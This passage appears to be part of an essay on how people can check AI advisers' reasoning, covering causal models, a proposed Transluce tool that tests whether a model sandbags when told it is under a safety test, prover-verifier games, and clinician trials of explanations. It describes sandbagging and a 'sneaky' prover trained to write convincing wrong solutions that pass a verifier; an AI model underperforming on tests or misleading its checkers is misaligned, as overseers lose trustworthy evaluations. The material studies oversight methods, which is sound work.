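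A medical adviser with an explicit model could report in the same way how its estimates depend on its assumptions. It might estimate that treatment raises mild patients' survival by 5 percentage points, and add that the gain shrinks by one point for every point by which the treated patients' survival would have been higher even without treatment. A doctor who knows how colleagues choose which patients to treat could then judge whether the gain is real. This helps only with assumptions that somebody has thought to list. A network trained on outcomes also depends on assumptions about how its data arose, but they aren't separate parts that a reader can adjust.

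### Turning questions into code

People can also test any kind of system from outside. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes an AI assistant that would turn questions about another model into programs that anyone could run. One question is whether a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does worse when tested. The program collects 20 tasks of some type and gives each to the model twice, once with and once without a label saying it is a safety test. Another language model rates the answers from 0 to 10. If the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program reports a gap.

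Someone still has to find the types of task that produce a gap. Transluce would train the assistant on records of programs that have already run, with the result placed before the description of the tasks. The assistant would learn to predict the description from the result, which would teach it to answer the question "if there was a gap, what were the tasks probably like?" Transluce plans to use about 100,000 programs with 10,000 inputs each, or a billion records. The programs' outputs provide the correct answers, so nobody has to label the records.

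Another program would test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. The assistant would write plausible reasoning that leads to a different conclusion, and the program would substitute it for the original. If the model still gave its first answer most of the time, the original reasoning probably hadn't determined that answer. A hospital could similarly change a patient's income or the doctor's stated opinion to find out whether its adviser's recommendation depends on either.

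Users could run the program themselves instead of trusting the assistant, but they would still have to trust that the program captures the question and, often, that a language model rates the answers fairly. A search for sandbagging may also miss it. The proposal has no results yet. Even if it works, these programs would only test claims about the adviser, such as whether it ignores how severe a patient's illness is. The hospital would still need evidence from patients to find out whether the treatment works.

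### Training for answers that are easy to check

Developers can also reward a model for giving answers that others can verify. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary. They first trained a language model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right became slower and less accurate.

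The researchers then set up a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A larger model, the prover, plays two roles. In its helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince the verifier. The researchers train the next verifier on the new solutions and repeat the game. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every wrong one from the sneaky prover.

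The verifier used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, yet the training also helped people. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, although the prover had become much better at mathematics. The sneaky prover's mistakes seemed to become harder for people to spot, but that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method therefore also produces a model that writes convincing mistakes. The method also needs problems with known answers, so a hospital couldn't apply it directly to treatments with disputed effects.

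The earlier method made solutions easier to check but less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for training on correctness alone. They instead train one model to solve the problem and a second to rewrite its solution in a form that is easy to check, while keeping the same answer. In their tests on 1,024 problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, against 22.3% for their version of the older method. That version may have scored so low partly because they gave the model no room to reason before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

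Once an explanation has been rewritten, we can no longer claim that the stated reasons produced the answer. This hardly matters in mathematics, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion however the solver found it. Medical reasons are rarely that conclusive. Suppose an adviser recommends surgery because of a pattern in a scan, and a second model writes an argument based only on the patient's symptoms. Even if every sentence in the argument were true, the doctor would have no chance to notice that a flaw in the scanner caused the pattern.

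### Do explanations help people judge advice?

Experiments suggest that explanations help people less than their designers hope. In a 2023 trial, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some cases included an AI model's predictions, and some of these came from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were coloured maps of the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

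| Advice shown | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

Some of the biased model's maps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, so an attentive reader could have noticed a problem. But the explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians judged invented cases online and may take more care with real patients. A coloured map also explains little, since it shows which parts of an image affected the model's diagnosis but not how.

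People don't necessarily check a model's advice better when the model is simple enough to understand completely, either. In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Participants who saw a two-input formula could predict its output better than those who saw a black box. But people who saw the inside of a model were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them.

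Explanations helped more when they made advice easier to check. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments with 731 people in which an AI system suggested the way out of a maze. Participants often accepted wrong suggestions on hard mazes. They accepted fewer when the explanation let them quickly see whether the suggested route was blocked, and when a correct answer earned them more money. People seem to weigh the effort of checking advice against the effort of accepting it.

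None of these trials compared a model that imitates experts with a causal model, but the maze experiments give some reason to prefer explanations that cite facts a person can look up. A doctor who reads that most specialists would wait can check only whether they would, whereas one who reads that 95% of treated mild patients survived, against 90% of untreated ones, can check both figures in the records and ask how colleagues chose whom to treat.
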